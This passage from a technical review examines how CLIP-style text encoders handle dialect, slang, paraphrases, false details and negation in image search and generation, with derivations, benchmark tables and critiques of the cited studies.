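L_KL = (1/M) Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ log(qᵢⱼ/pᵢⱼ), with M = 1,024.

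The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. For small changes, it is roughly half the variance of the changes in a caption's scores. As with the contrastive loss, an equal change in all the scores adds nothing to the loss, but a change in the order of the images usually does add to it. In effect, the loss trains the encoder to keep image search results the same.

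The table shows VQAScores for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last column covers standard prompts containing words that also have a dialect meaning.

| Method | Dialect prompts | COCO captions | Standard meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 57.8 | 75.5 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5 translates the prompt | 64.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| Retraining the part that draws | 60.9 | 65.0 | 52.1 |
| Dialect learning only | 78.0 | 67.1 | 46.3 |
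| Dialect learning and KL | 78.1 | 71.7 | 53.4 |
| Dialect learning, KL and polysemy control | 77.7 | 74.8 | 71.2 |

With all three losses, the dialect score almost equals the original model's 77.9 for the standard versions of the same prompts. Without polysemy control, the encoder learns the dialect meanings but largely loses the standard ones. The KL loss alone can't prevent this, perhaps because few COCO captions contain the affected words. The researchers also tried keeping each caption's vector close to its original direction or to its image's direction. Neither method helped much, with scores for standard meanings of only 46.4 and 46.5.

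The gain on dialect prompts probably depends on the encoder having seen the test words in training. Zhou and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of the prompts and tested on 10 per cent. They started with about three pairs of prompts per word, so the same word could easily appear in both training and test. A model can't learn what "brinjal" means from training on "kicks", so a score this close to the one for standard English suggests that most test words had appeared in training. The method looks like a good way to teach a model specific words, but there is no reason to expect it to handle words it wasn't trained on.

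The test sets were also small. The COCO test used only 50 captions, so the difference between 75.5 and 74.8 could easily be chance. The researchers report similar gains for Stable Diffusion XL, from 62.5 to 86.0, and for Wan 2.1, from 51.6 to 75.0, but the scores before and after may cover different prompts. The starting scores for Stable Diffusion XL are identical to its scores on all the short prompts in the benchmark, and those for Wan 2.1 are identical to its scores on all the detailed ones, while the later scores may come from the test portion only.

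Translating prompts with GPT-5 avoids retraining the encoder but helped less. A service can't reliably tell which prompts contain dialect, so it has to translate all of them. Language models sometimes mistook a dialect word for a typing error, as when "a photo of the matha" ("matha" means a monastery) became "a photo of the math". In another case, "a guy feeling blur", where "blur" is Singaporean English for confused, became "a blurry guy", and the generated image showed a blurred man. However, the comparison is biased towards retraining, because the new encoder had learned from the benchmark's word pairs and GPT-5 wasn't given them. Including a glossary in GPT-5's instructions would make the comparison fairer and might well correct errors like "math".

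The same training could work for search, since all three losses act on the text encoder and the KL loss keeps that encoder compatible with a gallery's existing image vectors. Training took less than an hour on one GPU, so developers could repeat it fairly often to add new words.

### Dialect grammar

Dialects differ in grammar as well as vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues used a program called Multi-VALUE to rewrite 300 standard prompts in African American English grammar, such as "There ain't no food on the table". With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the average score fell only from 85.2 to 83.9. Changing only the vocabulary lowered it to 65.4, and changing both lowered it to 63.8. Two other generators gave similar results.

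According to Zhou and colleagues, this happens because CLIP-style encoders tend to treat a text much like a bag of words, largely ignoring word order. This explanation fits the COCO-TP results, in which an unusual synonym did far more damage than a passive sentence.

Grammar matters more when a model has to answer a question. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used the same program to reword multiple-choice questions for language models. On one set of questions from Google users, Singaporean English grammar lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 87.7 to 84.6 per cent and Mistral 7B's from 85.4 to 79.8. Many newer image embedders start from language models, so dialect grammar may affect them more than it affects CLIP.

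Grammar can also change who appears in a picture without changing what they are doing. In *DrawL*, Williams, Fitzmorris and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,821 pairs of prompts about people for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The prompts in each pair differed only in a construction common in African American English, as in "A person with a pig who is real cute" and "A person with a pig who real cute". They generated four images per prompt and used a classifier to rate each person's skin tone on a ten-step scale.

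To measure the association between dialect and skin tone, they used Cramér's V. For two groups of pictures,

V = √(χ²/n),

where n is the number of people in the pictures and χ² measures how far the counts for each skin tone differ from those one would expect if dialect had no effect. V is 0 if the two groups have the same mix of skin tones and 1 if they have no tone in common. The result was 0.272 overall, with darker skin in the pictures from African American English prompts. The strongest effect was 0.730, for "finna", which means "about to". "Ain't" and double modals such as "should ought to" moved skin tones slightly in the other direction, perhaps because many white speakers in the American South also use them.

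The weaker effects are uncertain. With ten skin tones, χ² would average about 9 by chance alone. If each of the nine constructions had about the same number of prompts, V would be roughly 0.07 without any real effect. Four constructions have values between 0.10 and 0.15, not far above that, but the value for "finna" is much too high for chance to explain.

Williams and colleagues suggest that the model learned the link from captions in which people describe their own photos in their own dialect. They see a possible benefit, since speakers may like to see people who resemble them. But the link also means that the model shows fewer dark-skinned people to everyone else, for example when someone asks for a doctor in standard English. A search engine based on CLIP might rank photos of people in a similar way, but this is a guess, because DrawL tested only generation.

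### Slang, new words and emoji

The nearest evidence on slang in image search comes from tests of ordinary ambiguous words. *SemEval-2023 Task 1* (Raganato, Calixto and colleagues, 2023) asked systems to match an ambiguous word, given with one or two words of context, to one of ten images. At least one of the other images showed a different meaning of the word. For "bank erosion", the right image is a riverbank and a wrong one is a piggy bank. A large CLIP model chose the right image for 60.5 per cent of 463 English items, against 10 per cent for guessing. Some of the wrong images showed related things instead of other meanings, such as a zebra for the bird "crane", so ambiguity doesn't account for all the errors.

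Rewording such a query can help. In *Visual Word Sense Disambiguation with CLIP through Dual-Channel Text Prompting*, Bhattacharya, Perkins and colleagues (2026) averaged the vectors of several longer versions, including "a photo of bank erosion" and "bank in the context of erosion". The share of correct answers rose from 58.1 to 62.5 per cent, a gain of about 20 items. Replacing the query with a dictionary definition reduced the share to 46.2 per cent, probably because the program often chose the wrong definition. A search engine that looked up slang in a dictionary could make the same mistake.

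These tests use meanings listed in standard reference works. Slang meanings are probably harder, because they are rarer in captions and slang changes quickly. A model can't have learned a word coined after its training data ended. The encoder splits such a word into familiar pieces, which may not indicate its meaning. New slang is often an old word with a new meaning, though, which poses the same problem as "whip".

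Recent tests of new words use only text, so they don't measure image search. *KoNeoBench* (2026) and *CNeo-Bench* (2026) test language models on new Korean and Chinese words. *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content* (2025) found that existing methods scored low at defining Chinese buzzwords from posts that used them. If a language model handles a word poorly, an embedder built on that model is unlikely to do better.

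*The New Modality* (2018), published three years before CLIP, tested emoji as search queries for tweets with pictures. Its models scored each tweet for a fixed set of emoji, and using the picture alone worked slightly better than using the text alone or both together. For the eyeglasses emoji, the top four results all showed glasses and mentioned them in the text, but they counted as errors because the people who posted the tweets had used other emoji. CLIP would treat an emoji as part of the text, so its results could be quite different. Emoji would also be ambiguous for CLIP, just as words are, since a goat emoji can mean the animal or, in sports slang, the greatest player of all time.

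## Why do two wordings with one meaning give different results?

Two wordings of a query give different results because the text encoder places them at slightly different points, and many images score so similarly that this small difference reorders them. It is less clear why the encoder separates texts with the same meaning. Researchers have tested two proposed causes by intervention: how the text encoder learned language, and the gap between text and image vectors. A third proposed cause is that the training loss never compares two texts, but this has been tested mainly on images. The evidence that rare words contribute is mostly correlational, and researchers have not yet directly tested the idea that synonyms accompany different kinds of picture.

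### A five-degree turn

Two-dimensional vectors of length one are points on a circle, and a smaller angle between a text and an image means a higher score. Suppose a query is at 0 degrees and a rewording moves it to 5 degrees.

| Image | Position | Score for the query at 0° | Score for the query at 5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2° | 0.9994 | 0.9986 |
| B | −3° | 0.9986 | 0.9903 |
| C | +6° | 0.9945 | 0.9998 |

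The order changes from A, B, C to C, A, B, even though the two queries have a cosine similarity of 0.996 and no score changes by more than 0.01. Two very similar texts can therefore give different results when the changes in scores are not small compared with the differences between the images' scores.

### When do two images keep their order?

Suppose image u₁ scores higher than image u₂ for the text v. Its lead, or margin, is

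m = v · (u₁ − u₂).

For the reworded text v′, the margin becomes

m′ = v′ · (u₁ − u₂) = m + (v′ − v) · (u₁ − u₂).

The product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so the last term can reduce the margin by at most ‖u₁ − u₂‖ ‖v′ − v‖. The two images are certain to keep their order if

m > ‖u₁ − u₂‖ ‖v′ − v‖.

Two images are guaranteed to keep their order if the margin between them exceeds the distance between the images times the distance between the texts. On the circle, A leads C by 0.0049, which is less than 0.070 × 0.087 = 0.0061, so their order could change, and it does. A's lead over B, 0.0008, is also too small to guarantee their order, but A stays ahead because the query moves towards A.

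Two texts with a similarity of 0.95 are √(2 − 2 × 0.95) = 0.316 apart. If two images have a similarity of 0.8, they are 0.632 apart, and the margin would have to exceed 0.2. For two nearly identical photos, with a similarity of 0.98, it would still have to exceed 0.063.

Real margins are probably much smaller. In one example from *HiMo-CLIP* (2025), two later models related to CLIP score a picture against ten increasingly detailed captions. All 20 scores lie between 0.231 and 0.285, and 13 of the 18 steps from one caption to the next change the score by 0.004 or less. A search instead scores many pictures against one query, so these differences are only a rough guide to its margins, but the best matches in a large gallery are likely to be at least as close together.

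The guarantee therefore almost never applies to CLIP, although most rewordings change a margin by far less than the maximum. The small CLIP model's vectors have 512 entries. If the text difference and the image difference pointed in unrelated random directions, the margin would typically change by about 0.2/√512, or 0.009, which is still more than twice 0.004. The real change may be larger, because texts and images both vary mainly along a limited number of directions.

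Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, directly compared text distances with changes in rankings. They ran 190 queries from a video-search competition on about a million video frames, using seven CLIP-type models. Results for synonyms and paraphrases overlapped very little with the original results. Overlap was relatively high for punctuation changes, but even a full stop at the end of a query affected the ranking.

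They also calculated a "brittleness" index, the logarithm of the change in ranking divided by the cosine distance between the two texts (1 minus their cosine similarity). It was highest for trivial edits, and they conclude that CLIP overreacts to these. But the index is biased towards this result, because cosine distance is half the square of ‖v′ − v‖, while the change in a margin is proportional to ‖v′ − v‖. An edit that moves a text one tenth as far therefore changes the margins one tenth as much, but its cosine distance is one hundredth as large. If rankings change in proportion to margins, the ratio rises tenfold even though the model reacts no more strongly.

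### Why are larger galleries less stable?

If images are spaced every 5 degrees around the circle, the ten closest to a query span about 50 degrees, and turning the query by 5 degrees replaces one of them. If they are spaced every degree, the same turn replaces five, and if they are spaced every half degree, it replaces all ten.

In a real joint embedding, images differ in many directions, so adding more of them brings the ten best matches closer together much more slowly than it would in one dimension. If images filled D dimensions evenly, a gallery F times as large would shrink the width of the region containing the ten best by a factor of F^(1/D). The larger gallery in Cheng and colleagues' test had about 26 times as many photos as the smaller one, which would shrink that width by a factor of about 26 in one dimension but only about 1.5 in eight.

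In that test, rewording replaced about 1.5 times as many of CLIP's top ten results in the large gallery as in the small one. Real photos form clusters, so this match doesn't establish the number of dimensions. But it suggests that results become less stable only slowly as a gallery grows.

### The loss never compares two texts

CLIP's loss compares texts with images but never compares texts with each other. *IsoCLIP* (2026) finds that the only image-to-image comparison in the loss is between an image and itself, which does nothing to bring similar images together. *Mitigate the Gap* (2024) argues that such a loss alone can't produce meaningful distances between texts.

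*Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two captions at the same cosine distance r from an image. The captions could coincide or lie on opposite sides of the image. The paper gives the largest possible cosine distance between them as 2r, but the correct maximum is 2r(2 − r), which is larger when r is below 1. If each caption has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the image, their similarity to each other could be as low as −0.82.

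Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, object that training involves many pairs, not one. In two dimensions, a text that scores 0.6 on an image at (1, 0) could be at (0.6, 0.8) or (0.6, −0.8). If it also scores 0.8 on an image at (0, 1), only the first position is possible. In d dimensions, the scores on d images determine the text's vector, as long as none of the image vectors is a combination of the others. If the matrix U contains those image vectors as rows and s lists the scores, then

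v = U⁻¹s.

Herzog and Wang make this argument for image vectors, given their scores with texts, but it works equally well the other way round.

The argument shows that two texts with identical scores on all images must have the same vector, but not that training gives "kid" and "child" identical scores. Training compares each caption with its own picture and the other pictures in its batch, and the loss doesn't require the caption's scores to match those of a paraphrase. However far apart two text vectors are, their search results can differ only if at least one image's score differs.

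Mistretta and colleagues used one caption of a photo to search for the photo's other captions. With the small CLIP model, comparing text vectors directly gave an average precision of 37.7 per cent over three datasets. They then adjusted artificial image patches until the image encoder's output resembled the query's text vector, and searched with that output instead, which raised the average precision to 40.6 per cent. CLIP's text vectors evidently contain some information that a direct comparison misses. But two captions of the same photo often mention different things, so this isn't a test of paraphrases.

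Their evidence on changing the training loss comes only from image-to-image search. For ordinary CLIP models, converting the query image into a text-like vector improved results by two or three points. For SLIP, whose training also compares altered copies of the same image, the conversion raised the score only from 35.1 to 35.3 per cent.

Herzog and Wang doubt that the cause is the lack of comparisons between images in CLIP's training. On a simple set of cat and dog photos, CLIP reached an average precision of 87.1 per cent in image-to-image search, while DINOv2, an image encoder which is trained to compare images, reached 81.8. They argue that photos of two different animals can legitimately be similar in other ways. The same could be true of captions that share some details but not others, though Herzog and Wang did not test text.

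### Short, noisy captions

Cheng and colleagues attribute the differences to the text that CLIP learns from. Its 400 million captions are few compared with what language models train on, each lacks surrounding sentences, and many are noisy fragments. When they built the text encoder on a language model with frozen weights, results for paraphrases became considerably more stable. This is strong evidence that the text encoder's training matters, but it doesn't show which aspect of CLIP's captions causes the instability.

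The frozen model was a sentence transformer. Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* that such encoders are trained first on a large body of text and then on pairs of sentences with a contrastive loss. The improvement could therefore come as much from training the model to compare texts directly as from training it on more or cleaner text.

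They also found that a sentence transformer and DINOv2, trained separately, organise captions and photos in similar ways. For 5,000 COCO caption-photo pairs, they compared the similarities among the captions with those among the photos. The two sets scored 0.72 on an index where 1 means the same structure, and 0.01 when the pairs were shuffled. A model trained only on text evidently learns much of the structure that an image search needs.

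A model whose sentence similarity scores agree more closely with human ratings doesn't necessarily give more stable image results when a query is reworded. Cheng and colleagues found that the correlation with human ratings was 0.656 for CLIP and 0.752 for OpenCLIP, yet the two models' search results were about equally stable. A model with CLIP's design, trained on 12 million image-text pairs, had a correlation of 0.718, but its search results were much less stable than the original CLIP's.

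In Tran and Rossetto's test, a model with Meta's Llama 3 as its text encoder handled synonyms and paraphrases somewhat better than the other models, but it did consistently poorly on queries reduced to keywords. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that Llama 3 caused either result.

### Rare words

A text encoder may not learn a good vector for a word that is rare in its training data. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that CLIP gives higher scores to more frequent words. This is a correlation, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better match. The same study found that concrete words raised the scores of wrong pictures as well as right ones.

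The earlier results on species names and dialect words fit this explanation. Retraining a text encoder on pairs of dialect and standard prompts also made generated pictures more accurate. This comes close to an experimental test, but the training pairs directly matched equivalent words, so it didn't isolate the effect of word frequency. Researchers could do that by training two models on the same pictures and making a synonym common in one set of captions and rare in the other.

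Word rarity can't be the whole explanation, because "kid" and "child" are both common. In *SynCLIP* (2026), heat maps for "plane", "airplane" and "aircraft" highlight noticeably different parts of the same photo. Replacing "zebra" with the rare zoological name "hippotigris" or with two common words, "striped horse", also made an object detector less precise.

SynCLIP leaves the text encoder unchanged and retrains the image encoder so that the heat map for a plain label resembles the one the original model produces for a longer text with synonyms and a definition. It reports more consistent heat maps across different wordings. Because the text vectors don't change, the improvement must come from image vectors that respond less to the difference between synonyms. Changing either encoder can therefore reduce the effect of rewording.

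### Different words for different pictures

Some of the difference between synonyms may reflect how people use them. "Kid" may be more common in captions of family snapshots, and "child" in captions of school or medical photos. The contrastive loss would teach CLIP such a pattern. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the loss is lowest when the score of image u for text v is

s(u, v) = τ log [ p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v)) ] + constant,

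where p(u, v) is the probability that the image and the text occur together, and p(u) p(v) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. The difference between the scores of two texts on the same image is then

s(u, v) − s(u, v′) = τ log [ p(u | v) / p(u | v′) ],

where p(u | v) is the probability of the image given the text. Suppose a certain school photo is twice as likely to accompany "child" as "kid". At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, "child" should score 0.01 × log 2, or about 0.007, higher on that photo. This is enough to reverse many close rankings, even though the model has learned its training data correctly.

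The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The association between "finna" and darker skin in generated pictures shows that a model can link a way of speaking with what a picture contains. For ordinary synonyms, researchers could compare the pictures that accompany each word in a public collection such as LAION and check whether the differences predict CLIP's scores. If they do, making the results identical would remove information that some users want. Some people who search for "kid" may prefer informal photos, though others may choose the word without thinking about it.

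### The gap between texts and images

In CLIP, the text vectors form one cluster and the image vectors another, unlike in the circle example, where the queries were placed among the images. A typical score of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees between a text vector and an image vector. Tran and Rossetto suggest that this separation, known as the modality gap, may make the model more sensitive to small changes in a text.

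Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, explain how the gap between image and text embeddings can persist through training. The two encoders' embeddings start in tight, separate clusters. The loss becomes very small once each text is clearly closer to its own image than to any other, so further training does little to bring the clusters together. Under simplifying assumptions, Chowers and colleagues prove that the remaining gap is perpendicular to the differences within each cluster.

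They also show how the gap could make tags less stable. Random noise in the vectors of two category names tilts the boundary between their tags, and the tilt moves the boundary most at points far from the names. If the noise in each entry of a name's vector has variance σ², the change in one name's lead over the other has variance 2σ²D², where D is the image's distance from the midpoint between the names. With a gap of 0.8 and a distance of 0.6 in the other directions, D is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. Closing the gap reduces D to 0.6, so the typical change in the lead falls by 40 per cent.

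Chowers and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to text vectors and shifting all of them towards the image vectors. In several models, the shift made tags more stable without any loss of accuracy. The experiment directly changed the gap between text and image vectors, but it used noise rather than rewordings.

The same shift can't make an image search more stable under rewording. Adding one vector to all the texts, or to all the images, changes neither v′ − v nor u₁ − u₂, the two differences that determine how a margin changes. Chowers and colleagues prove that a perpendicular shift preserves the ranking for any query, including the reworded one, so the two lists of results would overlap exactly as much as before.

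Retraining can also close the gap, but it changes much else about the model. When Mistretta and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO at a temperature of 1, the gap closed. However, average precision in image-to-image search was 27.0 per cent, compared with 39.3 per cent after the same training at a temperature of 0.01. Herzog and Wang see the gap as normal rather than harmful. They note that SigLIP 2 has almost the same gap as its predecessor, even though SigLIP 2's training also compares images.

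Chowers and colleagues tested rewording with multiple-choice questions about photos. The program joined the question to each answer and chose the text closest to the photo. The researchers replaced the correct answer with another that people had given, and drew the wrong answers at random from the whole dataset. As they closed the gap, accuracy rose with the new answers but stayed the same with the original ones.

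It isn't clear why this worked. Random wrong answers are not rewordings, and Chowers and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover the test, because rewording moved the texts almost entirely within their own cluster. If all of the movement had been within the cluster, a perpendicular shift could not have changed which answer was closest. So the gain must come from a small movement along the gap, or from a shift that was not exactly perpendicular.

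## Can these models tell a paraphrase from a changed meaning?

CLIP often fails to tell a paraphrase from a caption with a different meaning. In one test, each photo comes with two correct captions that mean the same thing and a wrong one that swaps two of the objects. CLIP scored both correct captions above the wrong one for 45 per cent of the photos. People got all of them right, and random scoring would get 33 per cent right.

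A text encoder that gave every text the same vector would be perfectly stable under rewording but useless for search. An encoder that ignored word order would be stable when a sentence is rearranged, but it would also treat "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" as the same query. An evaluation should therefore test both whether scores stay stable under rewording and whether they change when the meaning does.

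Suppose a photo has the vector u, a correct caption v, its paraphrase v′ and a wrong caption w. The correct caption leads the wrong one by m = u · (v − w), and the paraphrase changes the score by d = u · (v′ − v). Both correct captions beat the wrong one if

m > 0 and m + d > 0.

With m = 0.02 and d = −0.03, the paraphrase scores below the wrong caption. If training moved every text vector halfway towards their average, m would shrink to 0.01 and d to −0.015, so the paraphrase would still score lower. The two wordings would return more of the same pictures, but the model would be no better at recognising a wrong caption.

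### Pairs and triples of captions

In Visual Genome Relation and Visual Genome Attribution, a model must choose between a correct and a wrong caption for a photo. The relation test swaps who does what, as in the dog and cat example above. The attribution test swaps properties, so that "red cat and blue dog" becomes "blue cat and red dog". Both belong to ARO, a 2023 benchmark that also tests word order.

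*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) reports average scores across all of ARO of 48.5 per cent for CLIP and 82.4 per cent for NegCLIP. NegCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on COCO with wrong captions that swap or shuffle the words of the correct ones. This training closely resembles the test, so the gain may not carry over to other changes of meaning. ARO also has no paraphrases, so a model could do well on it while accepting only one wording of each caption.

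*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) added paraphrases to SugarCrepe, an earlier set of caption pairs. In one of its 4,757 triples, the two correct captions are "A tractor and two boats beside the water" and "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water". The wrong one is "A tractor and two boats far from the water", which shares far more words with the first caption than the paraphrase does. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and two experts corrected them.

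In the version with the photo, a model passes a triple if both correct captions score higher than the wrong one. In the text-only version, the correct captions must be closer to each other than either is to the wrong one. A model that scored at random would pass a third of the triples in both versions. An encoder that gave every text the same vector would pass none, because a tie counts as a failure.

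| Change in the wrong caption | People, with photo | CLIP, with photo | CLIP, text only | NegCLIP, with photo | NegCLIP, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 100% | 45.2% | 19.7% | 55.3% | 34.7% |
| Two attributes swapped | 96.7% | 45.2% | 33.0% | 58.0% | 56.5% |
| One object replaced | 100% | 86.8% | 83.7% | 89.5% | 94.6% |
| One attribute replaced | 100% | 65.6% | 59.1% | 69.4% | 76.3% |
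| Relation replaced | 100% | 56.3% | 38.6% | 52.3% | 51.6% |

CLIP does well only when the wrong caption names a different object. When the wrong caption swaps objects instead, CLIP scores well below chance on the text-only test, so its errors are systematic. The wrong caption reuses nearly all the words of one of the correct captions, and CLIP's text encoder evidently gives those shared words more weight than their order.

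Dumpala and colleagues conclude that the text encoder is the bottleneck, because models do better with the photo than without it. But the text-only version is harder by design, since the wrong caption shares words with one of the correct ones, which makes the two score as more similar. And NegCLIP does better without the photo in two of the five rows.

Using a language model as the text encoder would help only partly. Two text embedders built on language models of about seven billion parameters averaged 67 and 69 per cent on the text-only triples, compared with 47 for CLIP's text encoder and 96 for people. On triples with swapped objects, they scored only 33 and 38 per cent.

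### When a false detail raises the score

Adding a false detail to a true description often raises CLIP's score. Kargi and colleagues started with short descriptions, such as "elephants", and added one false detail to each, for example that the elephants are away from a log when they are near it. They call the result a half-truth. They checked the details against the photos by hand and kept 509 comparisons on COCO.

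CLIP scored the short, true description higher in only 34.0 per cent of these comparisons, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random scores. It did so in 40.2 per cent of cases when the false detail was another thing in the scene, such as zebras, and in 27.8 per cent when the false detail was a relation.

One reason for the lower figure may be that a false relation usually names a second object that is in the photo. The log is there, for example, even though the elephants are not away from it. The short description doesn't mention that object, so a model that mainly checks which objects are present will give the longer description a higher score, even though it is false.

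CLIP could also just give longer texts higher scores, so Kargi and colleagues added a third description with a true detail. The correct ranking puts the description with the true detail first, then the short description, then the half-truth. CLIP produced this ranking in 18.9 per cent of cases, barely more than the 16.7 per cent expected from random scores.

Their remedy, CS-CLIP, trains on parts of captions as well as whole ones. A language model splits each caption into phrases such as "brown horse" and "horse near barn", then makes a small change to each phrase to get a wrong version, such as "white horse" or "horse inside barn". For a photo with vector u, a correct phrase p and its wrong version f, the main part of the new loss is

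−log ( exp(u · p/τ) / [exp(u · p/τ) + exp(u · f/τ) + Σ exp(u · p′/τ)] )

where the sum covers phrases p′ from the other photos in the batch. This is the contrastive loss with one specially chosen wrong answer added. CS-CLIP combines it, at half weight, with NegCLIP's loss on whole captions.

| Model | All half-truths | False thing added | False relation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.0% | 40.2% | 27.8% |
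| NegCLIP | 53.8% | 62.2% | 45.5% |
| CS-CLIP without the wrong phrases | 47.7% | 65.0% | 30.6% |
| CS-CLIP | 76.4% | 73.6% | 79.2% |

The wrong phrases account for most of the gain. Splitting captions into parts matters less, since putting the same kinds of error into whole captions raised the figure for relations even further, to 82.7 per cent, though the figure for added things reached only 66.5 per cent. Part of CS-CLIP's advantage may also come from using the same language model to write the errors for training and testing. When a different model wrote the test errors, the overall result fell to 67.2 per cent, still more than twice CLIP's 28.6 per cent on that set.

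CS-CLIP averaged 59.9 per cent accuracy in zero-shot tagging, compared with 63.6 for CLIP. Ordinary fine-tuning on COCO gave 62.0 per cent, a loss nearly half as large. The method works best when both encoders are trained, but a service would then have to recompute the vectors for its whole gallery. Training only the text encoder avoids this but reduced the half-truth result to 62.5 per cent.

Some of the "wrong" phrases used in training are actually correct, which teaches the model to reject valid descriptions. The software is meant to discard synonyms such as "sofa" for "couch", but an automatic check of 1,000 training phrases flagged about a quarter as correct descriptions of their photos. That estimate is rough, because the checker agreed with people on only 56 per cent of relation phrases.

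### Negation

A single "no" can reverse a caption's meaning, but CLIP often matches "no dog" with pictures of dogs. One likely cause is that few of the captions used for pretraining contain a negation. *Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of at most 0.7 per cent.

A negated caption can be false, such as "a dog with no ball" for a photo of a dog with a ball, or true, such as "a dog with a ball but no boy" for the same photo. *Omni-NegCLIP* (Xu, 2026) used a separate test for each case. In CC-Neg, a model must choose between a normal caption and one that negates something visible in the photo. In NegRefCOCOg, it must choose which of two pictures fits a caption that correctly describes something as missing. CLIP scored 65.7 per cent on CC-Neg and 57.7 per cent on NegRefCOCOg, compared with 50 per cent for guessing on either test.

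CoN-CLIP, an earlier model, fine-tunes CLIP's text encoder on captions with false negations. It scored 99.7 per cent on CC-Neg but only 55.2 per cent on NegRefCOCOg, slightly below the original CLIP. The negated caption in CC-Neg is always wrong, so a model can do well there by learning to reject negated captions without learning what the negations mean.

Xu trained a model on both kinds of negation, changing only the first six layers of the text encoder and its final projection. The model scored 99.6 per cent on CC-Neg and 64.6 on NegRefCOCOg. Recall on ordinary COCO searches also rose, from 40.9 to 48.9 per cent, but Xu tested no other general task.

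CLIPGlasses, from Xiao and colleagues, leaves CLIP unchanged and adds small networks that correct its score. One network takes the text encoder's output for "a sofa with no dog" and produces a vector n for the unwanted dog. Another looks at the text and the picture and chooses a penalty weight λ between 0 and 1. If a classifier detects a negation, the score becomes

s = u · v − λ max(u · n, 0).

In an invented example, a photo of a sofa with a dog has an original score of 0.30 and a "dog" score of 0.28. A photo of an empty sofa, the correct result, has scores of 0.27 and 0.15. Subtracting half the "dog" score (λ = 0.5) lowers the first photo to 0.160 and the second to 0.195, so the correct photo now ranks higher.

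The table compares this method with CoN-CLIP. The third column uses NegBench, which gives four captions per photo (affirmative, negated or mixed), so random guessing would score 25 per cent. CLIP's NegBench figure comes from *TNG-CLIP* (Cai, Thomason and Rostami, 2025), and its CC-Neg figure comes from Xu. The other figures come from Xiao and colleagues.

| Model | CC-Neg | NegBench, COCO photos | ImageNet tagging | Caltech101 tagging |
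|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.7% | 16.3% | 53.9% | 91.0% |
| CoN-CLIP | 99.7% | 25.7% | 51.0% | 88.9% |
| CLIPGlasses | 96.6% | 34.5% | 53.3% | 91.0% |

CLIPGlasses scores about three points lower than CoN-CLIP on CC-Neg, but it keeps nearly all of CLIP's tagging ability and does better on NegBench. Its lead on NegBench may be larger than the table suggests. Cai and colleagues report 15.7 per cent for CoN-CLIP, exactly ten points lower than the figure Xiao and colleagues give, and this score is consistent with their separate results for each kind of caption. The two papers report almost the same score for NegCLIP, so Xiao and colleagues may have miscopied the CoN-CLIP figure.

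CLIPGlasses is slow because it has to compute λ for every combination of text and picture. Making λ depend only on the text would allow a fast search with two vectors per query, v and n. In a test on CC-Neg, computing λ without the picture lowered accuracy only from 96.6 to 93.8 per cent.

Fine-tuning can do better than CoN-CLIP if the training captions are more varied. Cai and colleagues train their own model, TNG-CLIP, on new captions generated during training. For each photo, their method finds a similar photo in the batch, picks an object mentioned only in that photo's caption, and adds it to the original photo's caption in a phrase such as "but not a boy around". It also negates whole captions from unrelated photos. The image encoder stays fixed.

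| Model | Affirmative captions | Negated captions | Mixed captions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 21.9% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 16.3% |
| CoN-CLIP | 0.05% | 36.7% | 12.0% | 15.7% |
| TNG-CLIP | 68.8% | 44.8% | 43.3% | 52.5% |

TNG-CLIP scored 52.5 per cent, well above CLIPGlasses at 34.5, so leaving CLIP unchanged is not always the better choice. However, TNG-CLIP's training templates may resemble the test captions, which would favour it. TNG-CLIP also improved recall at 5 from 54.8 to 62.0 per cent on ordinary COCO captions, and from 47.9 to 61.1 on versions with negations.

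CoN-CLIP almost never chose an affirmative caption when it was the right answer. This severe overcorrection is the opposite of what CC-Neg would suggest, since a model that merely avoided negations would choose affirmative captions too often. CoN-CLIP's treatment of negation evidently depends on how the captions are worded, so a single negation test can be very misleading.

Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) found a smaller trade-off in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned a chest X-ray model to distinguish "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) from "no pleural effusion". Searches with negations improved by nearly 15 per cent with the better of two training methods, while searches without them became slightly worse. The test covered only 70 images and one diagnosis, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

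### Does better discrimination make paraphrases less stable?

Training a model to reject wrong captions sometimes makes it reject paraphrases too. Dumpala and colleagues' results let us separate the two effects because SugarCrepe and its extended version use the same original and wrong captions. Among cases where the original caption beat the wrong one, the last two columns below give the share in which the paraphrase also beat the wrong one.

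| Change in the wrong caption | Original wins, CLIP | Original wins, NegCLIP | Paraphrase also wins, CLIP | Paraphrase also wins, NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 59.2% | 75.4% | 76% | 73% |
| Two attributes swapped | 65.0% | 76.9% | 70% | 75% |
| One object replaced | 90.9% | 93.9% | 96% | 95% |
| One attribute replaced | 80.3% | 87.2% | 82% | 80% |
| Relation replaced | 70.5% | 74.5% | 80% | 70% |

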